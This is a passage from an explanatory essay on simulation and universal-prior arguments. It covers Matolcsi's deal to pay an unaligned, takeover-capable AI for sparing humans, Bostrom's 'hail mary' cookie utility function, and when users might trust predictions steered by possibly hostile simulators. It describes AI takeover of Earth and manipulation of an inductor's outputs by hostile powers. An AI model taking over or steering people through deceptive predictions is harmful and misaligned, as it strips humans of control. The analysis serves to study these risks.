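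Wyeth compares the inductor to someone who is amazed to be a thinking being instead of a rock, infers that a thinking creator must have wanted this, and starts to do what they think the creator wants. The users can reject that inference no matter how kind the creator would be.

The users also can't dismiss the matter by saying that simulators might want anything. A commenter on Matolcsi's post argues that the Oracle could just as well be in a simulation run by humans who won the war and now want to counteract the aliens' influence. Matolcsi answers that even simulators with opposite goals would want the users to cede power to an AI that served all the simulators. Benevolent simulators may want this too, unless they object to taking control. But such an AI would give human values very little weight if they are as unusual as the Oracle believes.

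### What the users might gain

A benevolent intervention could still save people who would otherwise die. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes one that humans could carry out if they build a friendly superintelligence. They would simulate societies that are about to build powerful AI and watch what happens when a hostile AI takes over. If the AI commits to leaving the humans on Earth in peace, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. Otherwise, it gets at most a server to run on. The AI has to commit before it is clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.

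Now consider an AI that has taken over a real planet Earth and wants as many paperclips as possible. Sparing the humans loses it one planet if its world is real and gains it ten if its world is one of these simulations. If q is its probability of being in such a simulation, it should spare them when

10q > 1 − q,

or when q is greater than one in eleven.

Unlike the trick in the Oracle story, this is one of the "reasonable deals" that Matolcsi would also accept from simulators, because the simulators give the AI something it values in return. Still, the deal is fair only on average over all copies of the AI. The AI in the real world gives up its planet and gets nothing. Users who made a similar deal would benefit only if they were in a simulation themselves or cared about copies of themselves who were.

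The deal also depends on there being enough successful humans to fulfill their side of it. The AI researcher Nate Soares objects that if success were as unlikely as winning 75 coin tosses in a row, the survivors could hardly obtain a single star for everyone else, even in exchange for everything they owned. Matolcsi does not think the chance is that small.

Christiano's "hail mary" is a much larger gamble, since the goals would come from the universal prior and human values might get only a fraction of the future. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), Bostrom describes a similar last resort that does not use the universal prior, and estimates how small a fraction might be enough.

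In Bostrom's version, people give their AI an additional desire that only distant AIs can satisfy. It wants them to build a "cookie", some cheap object such as a particular one-megabyte file. Apart from a tiny extra term, its utility function is

U = U₁(1 + γU₂),

where U₁ is the value of its main goal, U₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that build a cookie, and γ sets how much the cookies matter. If the main goal goes wrong and the AI wants only paperclips, it will still give up some of its resources to AIs that build cookies.

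Suppose this AI controls 10^11 galaxies, its main goal is linear in resources, and γ is 0.1. Persuading another 1% of alien AIs to build cookies is worth up to

10^11 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10^8 galaxies.

If the aliens capture 1% of the 10^8 galaxies, 1% of them have some human-friendly values, and those values have 1% of the influence within that group, humans get 100 galaxies. Bostrom's figures are 10^9 and a thousand galaxies, but the formula gives a tenth of each. Either share would be tiny to people who value every galaxy equally, but it would give people who mainly want to survive and live well most of what they want.

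Bostrom also describes how such help could go wrong. If people asked a distant AI for a program, it might send one that served its own ends. Civilizations might also create large numbers of AIs to get more influence. Helpers who communicated through beacons might know too little about Earth to help the particular people living there. Christiano's simulators, however, might know who those people were if they computed the target's history in detail.

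### When to trust a steered prediction

Suppose that the users somehow know that simulators have steered a prediction, and that it tells them to abandon their own plan. Let the best possible future be worth 100 to them. If the simulators are benevolent, following the prediction leads to a future worth 90, because the simulators keep a tenth for their own purposes. If the simulators are hostile, it leads to a future worth nothing. With odds of four to one that they are hostile, trusting the prediction is worth

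0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 0 = 18.

Whether that is enough depends on what the users could achieve by themselves:

| The users' own prospects | Value of ignoring the prediction | Value of trusting it | Chance of benevolence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60 | 18 | 67% |
| Poor | 20 | 18 | 22% |
| Desperate | 5 | 18 | 6% |

Trusting the simulators is better than ignoring them when b × f is greater than s, where b is the chance that they are benevolent, f is the value of following them if they are, and s is the value of ignoring them. People with good prospects have a higher s, so they should ignore some predictions that desperate people should follow.

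b must describe whoever is steering this particular decision, so it may be very different from the proportion of civilizations that are benevolent. Suppose benevolent and hostile simulators have equal weight, but the benevolent ones intervene only when the users are desperate, while the hostile ones always intervene. A steered prediction that reaches users with good prospects must then come from hostile simulators, so trusting it is worth nothing. If the users are desperate, a steered prediction is equally likely to come from either kind, and trusting it is worth 45.

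Hostile simulators could exploit users who followed this rule by making the inductor predict a catastrophe, so that the users believed they were desperate, and then offering a way out. The users therefore need an estimate of their own prospects that does not come from the inductor.
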